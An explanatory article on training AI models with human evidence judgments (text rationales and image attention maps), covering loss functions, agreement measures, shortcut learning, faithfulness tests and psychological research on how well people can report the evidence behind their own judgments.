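# How reliable human judgments of relevant evidence are as training targets for AI models

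## What it means to train a model on human judgments of evidence

Evidence supervision is a way of training AI models in which people supply the correct answers and, for some or all of the training examples, also mark the parts of the input that matter for the answer. The training procedure then pushes the model to rely on those parts. Each person's marking of an example is called an evidence judgment. For text, it consists of highlighted words or phrases, which researchers call a rationale. For images, it is a human attention map, which researchers gather from mouse clicks, drawings, eye tracking or games in which people sharpen a blurred picture.

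Models are trained on human judgments of evidence because ordinary training data give the answers without the reasons. If nearly every photograph labelled "cow" also contains grass, a model can score well by detecting grass. The grass is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A shortcut still works on new data of the same kind, so accuracy on those data (in-distribution accuracy) does not reveal it. It shows up in out-of-distribution accuracy, which is measured on data that differ from the training set in a known way, such as photographs of cows on beaches. People know that the label refers to the cow, so training a model on the evidence they mark might stop it from relying on the grass. Whether this works depends on how good the marks are.

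An early example for text is *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007). Annotators highlighted the words in film reviews that a reader would take as advice to see or avoid the film, such as "you will enjoy the hell out of American Pie". They mostly left plot summary unmarked. For each highlight, the researchers made a copy of the review with that passage deleted, then trained a classifier to be less sure of its classification of the copy than of the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on new reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

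In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed online workers a blurred photograph with a question about it and let them sharpen parts of it by rubbing them with the mouse. For one sports photograph, people sharpened the floor when asked about the type of surface, but the player and the racket when asked which game was being played. An evidence judgment therefore depends on the question as well as the input, and no single map of the picture's "important parts" would work for both questions.

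### Rewarding reliance on the marks, penalising reliance on the rest

To train on such marks, one needs a number for how much a model relies on each part of its input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient: the rate at which the model's output changes when one component of the input, say a pixel, changes slightly. Let xᵢⱼ be component j of training example i, let yᵢₖ be 1 if the example belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and let ŷᵢₖ be the probability that the model gives to that class. An annotator fills in a mask A, with Aᵢⱼ = 1 wherever a component should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

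L = −Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ log ŷᵢₖ + λ₁ Σᵢ Σⱼ ( Aᵢⱼ · ∂/∂xᵢⱼ Σₖ log ŷᵢₖ )² + λ₂ ‖θ‖²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The middle term penalizes the square of the gradient at components that the mask marks as irrelevant, and λ₁ sets its strength. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ. If the mask is all zeros, the middle term vanishes and training is ordinary.

Ross and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. Each training image had a small grey patch in a corner, and the shade of the patch encoded the digit; in the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on clean digits. These conditions were ideal because the researchers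 had planted the shortcut themselves and knew exactly which pixels to mark, which annotators of real data don't know.

Their penalty applies only to irrelevant inputs. They decided against forcing gradients to be large at relevant inputs, because a good model's gradients are often small even there when the case is clear-cut, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Other methods do reward reliance on what people marked as relevant. The film-review classifier, for example, is trained to lose confidence when a highlighted passage is removed. HINT, a 2019 method for answering questions about images, uses a loss that grows when the model's ranking of image regions by importance departs from the human ranking. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) re-examined HINT in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*.

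Many methods train a model on the task and on the human marks at once. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form as the task loss plus λ times a distance between the model's importance scores and the human marks. A squared difference pulls the scores of marked words towards 1 and those of unmarked words towards 0. A looser version requires only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one, which leaves more room for errors in the marking.

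Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they need not mark everything and could skim passages that looked unpromising, so an unmarked sentence may hold good evidence that the annotator didn't need. A loss that rewards reliance on the highlights still works despite such omissions, but one that penalises reliance on everything else wrongly teaches the model that the omitted evidence is irrelevant. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with rationales, therefore distinguishes rationales that are sufficient for the answer from comprehensive ones, in which annotators have marked all the evidence. On the film reviews, training on the highlighted phrases alone gave worse results than training on the reviews with the highlights cut out, which suggests that the highlights were not comprehensive.

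### Plausibility and faithfulness

If training succeeds, the model's importance scores will resemble the human marks, which can mean two things. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Researchers working on evidence supervision usually define plausibility more narrowly, as a measure of how closely the model's explanation matches human evidence judgments.

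A model's explanations can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations from ones people wrote. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to how the system reached its answer. Highlights can have the same problem. Many methods apply the loss to attention weights, which control how a neural network mixes information from different words. By the last layer, the network's representation of each word already contains information from its neighbours, so attention can move onto the marked words while the unmarked ones still influence the answer through them. DeYoung and colleagues say this entangling is probably why attention weights are generally poor explanations. Input gradients are less prone to this problem, but they describe the model's behaviour only very close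 to each input. A large change to a pixel can flip the answer even if the pixel's gradient is near zero.

An explanation can also seem absurd to people and still be true of the model. For the network trained on the doctored digits, the gradients highlighted the grey patch in the corner. People don't read digits that way, but the network did rely on the patch, and the explanation was useful because it showed this.

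Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people cannot see a model's reasoning. The common tests instead delete words and measure how the model's confidence changes. Let m(x) be the model's probability for its answer on the full text x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out. Comprehensiveness is m(x) − m(x without r), and it should be large because removing the words the model relied on should lower its confidence. Sufficiency is m(x) − m(r alone), and it should be near zero or below.

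These tests can give conflicting results. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on hate speech data in several ways and scored them on both plausibility and faithfulness. A model with attention fitted to graded human marks matched the human highlights much better than one that had first learned to fill in hidden rationales (0.681 against 0.504 on an overlap score). It was less faithful when measured by comprehensiveness (0.406 against 0.479) but more faithful when measured by sufficiency, where lower is better (−0.033 against 0.067). Part of the problem is that deletion leaves broken sentences unlike those in the model's training data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem.

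The distinction still matters for accuracy. In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) examined 4 million predictions by models that answer questions about synthetic images. When a model's explanation scored well on faithfulness, the chance of a correct answer rose with how closely the explanation matched the correct evidence, from roughly one in eight for the weakest matches to nine in ten for the closest. When the explanation scored badly on faithfulness, the match had essentially no relationship to correctness. This is a correlation, as Ying and colleagues say, but it is still a good reason not to read a rise in plausibility as a rise in competence.

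### How to measure agreement

The marks themselves need checking too, and the usual check is whether different people mark the same things. Three measures recur in this literature.

Das and colleagues compare two attention maps by shrinking each to a 14 by 14 grid, ranking its 196 cells by attention, and correlating the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Rank correlation suits attention maps because it depends only on the order, so it doesn't matter whether one map is sharply peaked and the other diffuse.

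Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement using the formula α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same marks were placed at random. The correction matters a great deal for rationales because most words go unmarked. If two people each highlight a random tenth of a text, they will agree on 82% of the words on average, mostly words that neither highlighted, but their alpha will be about zero. The alphas for rationales are 0.49 and 0.62 in the two hate speech datasets that Muscato and colleagues used.

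Overlap F1 compares the words a model highlights with the words a person highlights. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that the person also marked, recall (R) is the share of the person's words that the model found, and F1 is 2PR/(P+R). If a person marks four words, a model highlights six, and three coincide, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.6. A stricter variant compares whole passages and counts a match only if the overlap exceeds half of the two passages' union. If each set of words in this example is a single passage, the overlap is three words out of a union of seven, so the passages don't match.

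F1 does not correct for chance, so comparing scores across datasets can be misleading. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) report that rationales cover an average of 46% of the words in a set of film-review snippets and 21% in a set of sentence pairs. A model that highlights every word would have an F1 of about 0.63 on the snippets and 0.35 on the pairs.

Training sets often pool several people's marks, which raises the question of how much pooling helps. Suppose that each person's map is a common signal plus that person's own random error, and that two people's maps correlate at r. Averaging k people leaves the signal alone and divides the variance of the error by k. The reliability of the average, meaning its expected correlation with the average of another k people, is then

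kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With r = 0.5, three annotators give 0.75 and ten give 0.91.

The same assumptions imply a limit on how well any model can score against a single person. Even a perfect predictor of the average judgment cannot predict one person's random error, so its correlation with that person's map is at most about √r, which is called the noise ceiling. For r = 0.5 the ceiling is 0.71, so a model that reaches 0.70 can barely improve on this measure.

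Both results assume that people's errors are independent. If most annotators make the same mistake, such as favouring the middle of the picture regardless of where the evidence is, the formulas count it as signal. Suppose half of the variance in each map reflects the true evidence, a quarter reflects a bias that everyone shares, and a quarter is individual error. Two people's maps then correlate at 0.75, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.97. But even the average of infinitely many maps would correlate with the true evidence at only √(0.5/0.75), or 0.82. Adding annotators cannot overcome this limit, and no agreement statistic can reveal the shared bias.

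### When the same penalty helps and when it harms

A model with two inputs is enough to see what such a mistake does in training. Let the quantity to predict be y = x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero and unit variance, and let annotators mark only x₁ as evidence. The model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so its gradient with respect to x₂ is simply w₂. Training with a penalty on that gradient minimises

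(1 − w₁)² + (0.5 − w₂)² + λw₂²

which gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5/(1 + λ). With no penalty the model learns the true weight, 0.5. With λ = 1 it learns half of it, 0.25.

If x₂ is real evidence that the annotators overlooked, it still predicts y in new data, and the penalty raises the squared error from zero to (0.5 − 0.25)² = 0.0625. If x₂ is instead a shortcut whose sign flips at test, so that y = x₁ − 0.5x₂, the penalty lowers the squared error from (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1.0 to (0.5 + 0.25)² = 0.5625. The training data, the annotators' marks and the penalty are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from the training data whether the annotators were right to leave x₂ out.

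In-distribution accuracy also cannot show whether the penalty will help. On data like the training data, the penalty raises the error by 0.0625 in both cases, including the one in which it later prevents a much larger error.

### What a claim of benefit has to survive

Published results show why models trained on human rationales need out-of-distribution tests. Joshi and colleagues trained models on short film-review snippets with and without human rationales. With one common pairing of importance score and loss, accuracy on further snippets hardly moved (94.2% without rationales, 94.1% with them), but accuracy on long film reviews from another dataset rose from 89.8% to 95.5%. With a different loss but the same rationales and importance score, accuracy on the long reviews was 84.5%. The baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of almost seven points over three training runs, so the size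 of any single gain is uncertain.

Kamp and colleagues ran a broader test, with four small language models on 14 tasks. Rationales improved the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about as many as expected by chance, and only ten of those gains were consistent according to their bootstrap intervals. The most interesting gain was in recognising arguments, where one model improved by 14% on unfamiliar topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones.

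An out-of-distribution gain still does not show that the human marks caused it. The penalty shrinks weights, and shrinking weights can help whatever the marks say. Ross and colleagues note that a mask of all ones, which singles out nothing, can improve generalisation by itself. A random-evidence control tests for this by repeating the same training run with random, shuffled or inverted marks. In the two-input example, a random version penalises x₁ or x₂ by the toss of a coin for each training example, and an inverted version always penalises x₁. The squared errors at λ = 1 are:

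| Penalty falls on | x₂ works as in training | x₂ flips sign at test |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1.0 |
| x₂, as the human marks imply | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| x₁ or x₂ at random | 0.139 | 0.806 |
| x₁, inverted marks | 0.25 | 1.25 |

When the shortcut flips, random marks produce more than two fifths of the improvement that human marks do. Comparing the human marks only with the unpenalised model would therefore attribute the whole improvement to the annotators' judgment. The fair comparison is between human marks, at 0.806, and random marks, at 0.5625. This gap can disappear in practice, as Shrestha and colleagues found when random image regions improved question-answering models as much as human ones did.

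Human marks work better than random ones, so they carry information, though perhaps not information that only people could supply. Comparing them with machine-made rationales is a stricter test. In *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010) generated rationales for reviews by computer and found them just as helpful as human ones. Joshi and colleagues got 95.8% on the long film reviews by marking every word found in ready-made sentiment word lists, slightly more than they got with rationales that people had marked for each text.

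Annotators who mark evidence could have spent the time labelling more examples, so a marked dataset should be compared with a larger unmarked one. Zaidan and colleagues timed four people and found that marking rationales roughly doubled the work for three of them. At that rate, 800 reviews with rationales take as long as 1,600 without, and the resulting accuracies were 89.3% and 88.5%. The test set had only 200 reviews, so the difference amounts to fewer than two of them, and the two uses of time look about equally effective. Marking only half of the 800 reviews gave 89.2%, which makes rationales look like the better use of time. The fourth annotator, however, took four and a half times as long with rationales as without, and at that pace could have labelled 3,600 reviews in the time it took to label and mark 800. That is more than the whole dataset contained. Joshi and colleagues made the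 comparison for out-of-distribution accuracy, where rationales help more, and found that an hour spent on rationales improved accuracy more than an hour spent on labels.

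## Whether people can report the evidence behind their own judgments

Psychologists had doubts about people's explanations of their own judgments long before anyone trained a model on annotators' highlights, which are naturally read as explanations of why the annotator chose a label. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) ran a series of small experiments in which they changed one feature of a situation, measured whether the change affected people's responses, and then asked people what had influenced them.

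In one experiment passed off as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was of the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

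In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had picked to prompt a particular answer later. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, made students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, memorising the pairs raised the share of intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but these reports matched the real effect poorly. For some words, nobody reported an influence, while for others the number of students who reported one was up to 2.4 times the number probably influenced.

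The experiment closest to a highlighting task used a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some of the 152 readers read the whole scene, and the others read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Cutting these passages changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. The readers' explanations therefore failed a test much like the deletion test for a model's faithfulness.

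Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly infer what influences their judgments rather than observe it. They do this by asking whether a given factor would plausibly have that effect. Their reports are right when the real influence is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. If so, someone who was never in the situation should be able to give equally good answers.

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, which the 1977 article describes, tested this prediction. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Outsiders who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings. The correlations were:

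| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where the culture has clear ideas about what should count, but their reports about the other judgments were no better than chance. They agreed closely with the outsiders on all the judgments. Because the true influences were known, the agreement on those other judgments can be recognized as shared bias.

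Each correlation covers only five facts, which is reason for some caution. Smith and Miller (1978) reanalysed the data and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

### How far the objections go

Smith and Miller also disputed the interpretation of the stockings experiment, and Newell and Shanks (2014) develop their argument in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Suppose shoppers work from left to right, compare each pair with the one before, and prefer the new pair unless it is worse. If the stockings are identical, they will end up with the rightmost pair. Position matters only because it sets the order of inspection, and a shopper who says they chose on quality is describing their rule correctly. Similarly, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's has not chosen by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025)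 also distinguishes a decision process from its causes, and argues that critics have faulted introspection for missing the causes.

This argument is a persuasive defence of the shoppers' self-knowledge, but it gives less support for using their judgments as data. The shoppers still believed that one pair was better, and if they had marked the parts that made it better, they would have marked differences that did not exist.

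Other objections concern how the experimenters asked. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the data do not hold up once demand characteristics (cues that tell participants what the experimenter expects) are considered. Asking participants whether a passage added to a story's impact may suggest to them that it did. Nisbett and Wilson conceded this possibility and acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They had also deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they predicted what would have an effect no better than their participants did.

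Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that verbal reports are usable as data if people give them while the thought is still in mind. Newell and Shanks similarly want researchers to ask people about a judgment while they are making it or as soon as possible afterwards. A highlighting task meets this standard fairly well, since the text is still in front of the annotator. But Nisbett and Wilson's participants also answered within seconds or minutes, so asking them sooner would probably not have been enough to make their reports accurate.

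### Stated weights and recovered weights

A separate line of research studies people who make the same kind of judgment many times. A stockbroker, for instance, rates a long list of stocks, each described by the same cues x₁ to xₙ, such as growth potential and earnings ratio. A regression then finds the weights b that best reproduce the ratings:

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

The broker also states how much each cue counted, often by dividing 100 points among the cues. If the stated weights correlate highly with the recovered ones, the broker has good self-insight.

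Slovic and Lichtenstein's review of this work, *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing* (1971), found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison. Judges tended to overstate the minor cues and understate the major ones. When Slovic and colleagues tested 13 professional stockbrokers the following year, the correlation was only 0.34, and each of the eight cues was the most important according to at least one broker.

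Nisbett and Wilson were more surprised that the stated and recovered weights matched at all. They attributed the match to training, since brokers and clinical psychologists learn explicit rules for weighing cues and can recite them without observing their own thinking. They suggested that researchers test for real self-insight by also asking judges what weights a colleague uses, then checking whether judges' reports about themselves predict decisions any better than their reports about the colleague do.

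A low correlation can also result from the method. Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that the comparison involves two reconstructions of the judge's policy, one statistical and one verbal, and either can be wrong. Newell and Shanks illustrate statistical failure with an example from Harries and colleagues (2000). A doctor treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs because they usually occur together in real patients. Suppose the doctor's rating equals the blood-pressure score for half the patients and the weight score for the other half. If the experimenters have made the two scores independent, with equal variance, the regression gives each a weight of 0.5 and explains only half the variance in the ratings. The doctor then seems to lack self-insight, despite truthfully reporting that both cues were decisive.

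Reilly and Doherty (1989, 1992) showed judges an array of weight profiles and asked them to pick out their own. Judges did this so well that Reilly and Doherty called the degree of insight "astonishing", even though the usual correlations for the same people were poor to moderate, as in earlier studies. Some participants said they had remembered the numbers they had assigned. Harries and colleagues made this less likely by waiting ten months after doctors had made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients, each with 13 cues. Each doctor then saw 12 bar charts of recovered weights, one of them their own, and chose the three that looked most familiar as a description of their policy. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

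So people seem to know more about their judgments than they manage to state. Annotators, however, have to produce their highlights from scratch, which is closer to dividing up 100 points than to picking out a profile. Choosing among several ready-made highlightings of the same text might draw on more of what they know. Reilly and Doherty also found that the weights recovered from judges' decisions almost always predicted held-out decisions better than the weights the judges stated, so a model meant to imitate a judge may learn more from the judge's decisions than from the judge's own account of how they were made.

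Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that no experimental research programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, despite its fame. More recent evidence is more favourable to self-report. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described in a table of nine attributes, and then report how much each attribute had counted. The researchers fitted several models of choice, including shortcuts such as deciding on a single attribute. Only 40% of participants weighed and added the attributes as the older regression studies had assumed everyone did.

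The weights people stated correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. People who used only one attribute, and so only had to name it, raised these averages, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for working out the weights. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants knew something about their choices that observers could not infer.

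This is good evidence against the claim that outsiders always do as well, but it comes from favourable conditions. The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table had already divided each option into named attributes. Someone who marks a review or a photograph has to decide what the parts are before saying which mattered.

### What a highlight leaves out

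In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) applies this psychology to datasets of annotators' explanations. He distinguishes evidence, which highlights record, from an account of how the evidence leads to the label. For example, an annotator might highlight two sentences to support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The first introduces the album, and the second gives a release date in July 1997 for "it". A reader must also work out that "it" means the album, and the highlights don't record that step. A model trained on highlights can therefore learn to find the right sentences and still combine them wrongly.

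Asking annotators to write out the missing steps may not help much, because explaining a label takes more understanding than assigning it. For example, most drivers can predict that turning the key will start the car, but few can explain why. e-SNLI is a dataset in which people explain whether one sentence follows from another. Tan gives examples from it in which the explanation only repeats the conclusion or gives an invalid reason. People also write explanations for wrong labels, so being able to explain a label doesn't show that the explanation is valid.

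Tan is most doubtful about what he calls discovery tasks, where the label comes from events in the world, such as how popular a tweet becomes or whether a treatment works. People may not know the answer in these tasks, let alone the evidence for it. In emulation tasks, where a model learns to reproduce human judgments, we can at least expect people to get the label right.

### Three questions in one task

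The question "Why does this text have this label?" is too open for annotators, so researchers ask narrower ones. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film. Annotators for another sentiment dataset had to mark all the words that reflect the sentiment, and those for a fact-checking dataset had to pick sentences that would by themselves give strong reason to believe or reject a claim. Tan warns against treating the answers to these questions as the same kind of data, and the wording of the question does affect what people mark.

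Highlighting instructions of this sort can fail to distinguish between what the annotator used, what would convince another person, and what determines the label. The stockings example shows how much these can differ. The shoppers' choices depended on the order in which they inspected the pairs. Citing the knit or the sheerness would have convinced a friend. The pairs were all the same, so nothing determined which was best.

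Even experts can misread a question about which evidence they used. Newell and Shanks suggest that judges asked to rate a cue's "importance" may rate how well it predicts the outcome in general, when the researcher wants to know how much they relied on it. Their ratings would then count as poor self-insight, but might be more useful for training a model.

A training target needs to identify what determines the label, meaning whatever would change the correct answer if it were changed, including in data unlike the training set. An accurate report of what the annotator used can be a worse target than an inaccurate one. Someone who recognises a distant cow partly by the pasture around it would, if perfectly self-aware, mark some of the grass, and a model trained on that mark would learn to use grass as a shortcut. Marking only the cow would misdescribe how the person recognised it but would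 still be the right target. Nisbett and Wilson's findings are therefore less damaging to evidence supervision than they first appear, because if annotators mark what they think should matter, their marks are useful wherever they are right about that.

Whether a passage would convince another person is a less secure basis for identifying evidence. A persuasive passage is often real evidence, but it can be sufficient without being comprehensive. A reader who shares the annotator's mistaken theory will also find the wrong passage convincing.

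When the label is itself a human reaction, such as how much readers like an applicant, the evidence that influenced people is also the evidence that determines the label. Errors in their self-reports therefore become errors in the training target. In the job-applicant experiment, readers' accounts of what affected their liking correlated at −0.31 with the real effects, so a model trained to rely on the facts they named would have learned to rely on the wrong ones. For labels like these, it is safer to change or remove a passage and collect new ratings, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the Updike scene, than to ask readers which passage affected them.

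## Where people look to answer questions about images

Researchers can avoid depending on people's accounts of their own evidence by hiding the evidence and recording which parts people uncover. Das and colleagues did this in the study of blurred photographs described earlier. They produced VQA-HAT, a set of human attention maps for visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. About 800 online workers made maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions. Later training methods such as HINT used these maps.

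### Three ways of asking

Das and colleagues tried three interfaces. In the first, workers saw the blurred picture and the question, and sharpened regions until they could type an answer. They often swept lightly over large areas looking for something useful, and they didn't always know when they had sharpened enough. When asked how many players were visible, a worker might find two, answer "2" and never uncover the third. The second interface also gave workers the correct answer and told them to sharpen only what someone else would need to answer the question. The third added the original sharp picture.

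A second group of people then tried to answer the questions from the sharpened pictures:

| What the second group saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Maps made without the answer | 75.2% |
| Maps made with the answer | 78.7% |
| Maps made with the answer and the sharp picture | 71.2% |
| The whole picture, sharp | 80.0% |

The third interface gave workers the most information but produced the least useful maps. Das and colleagues thought the task was counterintuitive because workers who could see a sharp picture had to imagine what someone without it would need. They judged the second interface the best of the three.

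These scores would be easier to interpret alongside a score for the fully blurred picture, because people can guess many answers from a rough outline or from the question alone. If they scored 60% that way, for example, the second interface would recover almost 19 of the 20 points lost to blurring, and the third only 11. The interfaces may therefore differ more than they appear to in the table.

They also collect different kinds of evidence judgment. A map from the first interface records where the worker searched, including places that proved useless. A map from the second shows what the worker thinks would lead another person to an answer already known to be right. Workers on such platforms also earn more by finishing quickly, which discourages them from sharpening more than they need to. A region left blurred may therefore still hold good evidence, as may the unmarked sentences in Zaidan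 and colleagues' film reviews.

### Agreement and the middle of the picture

Das and colleagues collected three human attention maps for each validation question. Maps that two people made for the same question had an average rank correlation of 0.623. Two leading models of the time had learned where to attend only from whether their answers were right or wrong, and their attention maps correlated with the human maps at about 0.25 to 0.26. A saliency model, which predicts where people look when they view a picture freely, reached 0.497 without receiving the question.

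Most of the saliency model's success came from a preference for the middle of the picture. A plain central blob, the same for every picture and question, correlated with the human maps at 0.458 and with the saliency maps at 0.877. To control for this centre bias, Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the blob and scored the models on the rest:

| Compared with human maps | All maps | Centre-biased maps removed |
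|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention model | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention model, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |

With this filter, the co-attention model does better than the saliency model, which fits the idea that the co-attention model makes some use of the question. But the filter keeps only cases in which people sharpened the edges of the picture more than the middle, and any method that favours the middle is bound to do badly on those.

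A partial correlation is a gentler correction, because it keeps all the maps and removes only what they share with the blob. If two maps correlate with each other at r, and with the blob at a and b, their partial correlation is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The published averages give only a rough estimate, because each is a mean over many pictures. By this estimate, the saliency model still correlates with the human maps at about 0.22, and two people's maps correlate with each other at about 0.52. People therefore agree on a good deal besides the middle of the picture, and the saliency model is more useful than its filtered score suggests.

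Centre bias isn't always an error. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and the people who wrote the questions were looking at the photographs, so the evidence is often there. But eye-movement researchers have found that this doesn't fully explain the bias. Tseng, Carmi and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying center bias of observers in free viewing of dynamic natural scenes*, tried to separate five causes, including the photographer's framing, viewing strategy and the position of the screen. Experiments often begin with a marker in the middle of the screen. Tatler (2007) showed that the marker alone does not account for the bias, but *The temporal evolution of the central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2016) reports that the bias shrinks when viewers have to delay their first eye movement. In *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of its Position on the Display*,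 viewers' first few fixations favoured the middle of the picture wherever it was on the display, though its distance from the marker also had an effect.

Most viewers share this bias towards the middle of the image, whatever its cause. A model that learns the bias from maps of where they look has learned a shortcut. It will do well on photographs composed in the usual way and worse on images such as security footage, where nobody has framed the subject.

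### How a network can agree with people better than people do

Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, trained a network to predict the VQA-HAT maps from the picture and the question. The network's maps correlated with those of the three validation annotators at 0.668 on average, higher than the 0.623 correlation between one person's maps and another's.

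This doesn't mean that the network is better than people at locating the evidence. When we compare two people's maps, both contain random error. The network has learned from tens of thousands of maps, so its predictions contain little of any one person's error, and when we compare them with a person's map, only that person's map is noisy. The limit for such a predictor is the noise ceiling, √0.623, or about 0.79, and the network reached about 85% of it.

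Averaging a few people's maps has the same effect. Under the same assumption of independent errors, the average of k people's maps correlates with a new person's map at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.623 and k = 2, this gives 0.69. The network therefore predicts a person's map a little better than one other person's map does, and a little worse than the average of two other people's maps.

The ceiling counts annotators' shared bias as signal. The central blob alone reaches 58% of the ceiling, so training a network to match the maps rewards it for learning the bias along with the evidence. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that annotators differ and that a correct map is hard to define, but conclude that making the model's attention more human-like is the best choice. That follows only if the average human map is a good target. When they tested this by training a question-answering model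 on the network's maps, accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points.

### What eye tracking adds

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention in Reasoning*, raise another doubt about the mouse maps, which may not accurately reflect the attention of people doing the task because they were made on blurry pictures. The team recorded eye movements instead. Twenty people wearing virtual-reality headsets read a question, looked at a picture for three seconds and then answered. The main set has 1,422 questions about 987 pictures, and the relevant objects never cover more than 4% of a picture, so participants had to search for them.

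Chen and colleagues measured agreement by building a map from where half of the participants looked and testing it on the other half. AUC is the probability that the map gives a higher value to a point where the second group looked than to a point where it did not. The result was 0.895, compared with 0.5 for chance. Centre bias also raises this number, since a map with only a central blob would give higher values to many of the points where people looked.

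Much of the agreement in where people look does not depend on the question. Chen and colleagues had gaze data from at least two different questions for 299 pictures, and the combined gaze maps for two questions about the same picture had a rank correlation of 0.709. The overlap fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.439 in the third, as people moved from taking in the scene to finding what they needed. Centre bias also weakened, with the correlation between gaze and a central blob falling from 0.47 in the first second to 0.15 afterwards. Anyone using gaze as a training target could therefore discard the first second and lose mostly fixations from taking in the scene, although the later fixations still include some searching.

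The participants answered 78% of the questions correctly, so Chen and colleagues could compare where people looked when they were right and when they were wrong. They broke each question into steps. To answer "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", a person has to find the jeans, the girl and the bag. They rescaled each gaze map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged its values inside the box around each relevant object. For all eight kinds of step, people who answered correctly looked more at the relevant objects. The gap was widest for steps that identify a property of an object, such as its colour (4.17 for correct answers against 2.03 for incorrect ones), and narrowest for steps that require two earlier findings to both be true (2.26 against 1.54).

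The two groups' gazes were much more alike in their overall distribution. AUC was 0.895 among people who answered correctly, 0.864 among those who answered incorrectly, and 0.872 between the groups. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when groups differ greatly in how much they look at the few places that matter. It makes sense to leave out the gaze of people who answered incorrectly, but this is possible only if the dataset records their answers. It is less clear that looking in the right place caused the right answers, because people may also keep looking at the bag after they recognise it.

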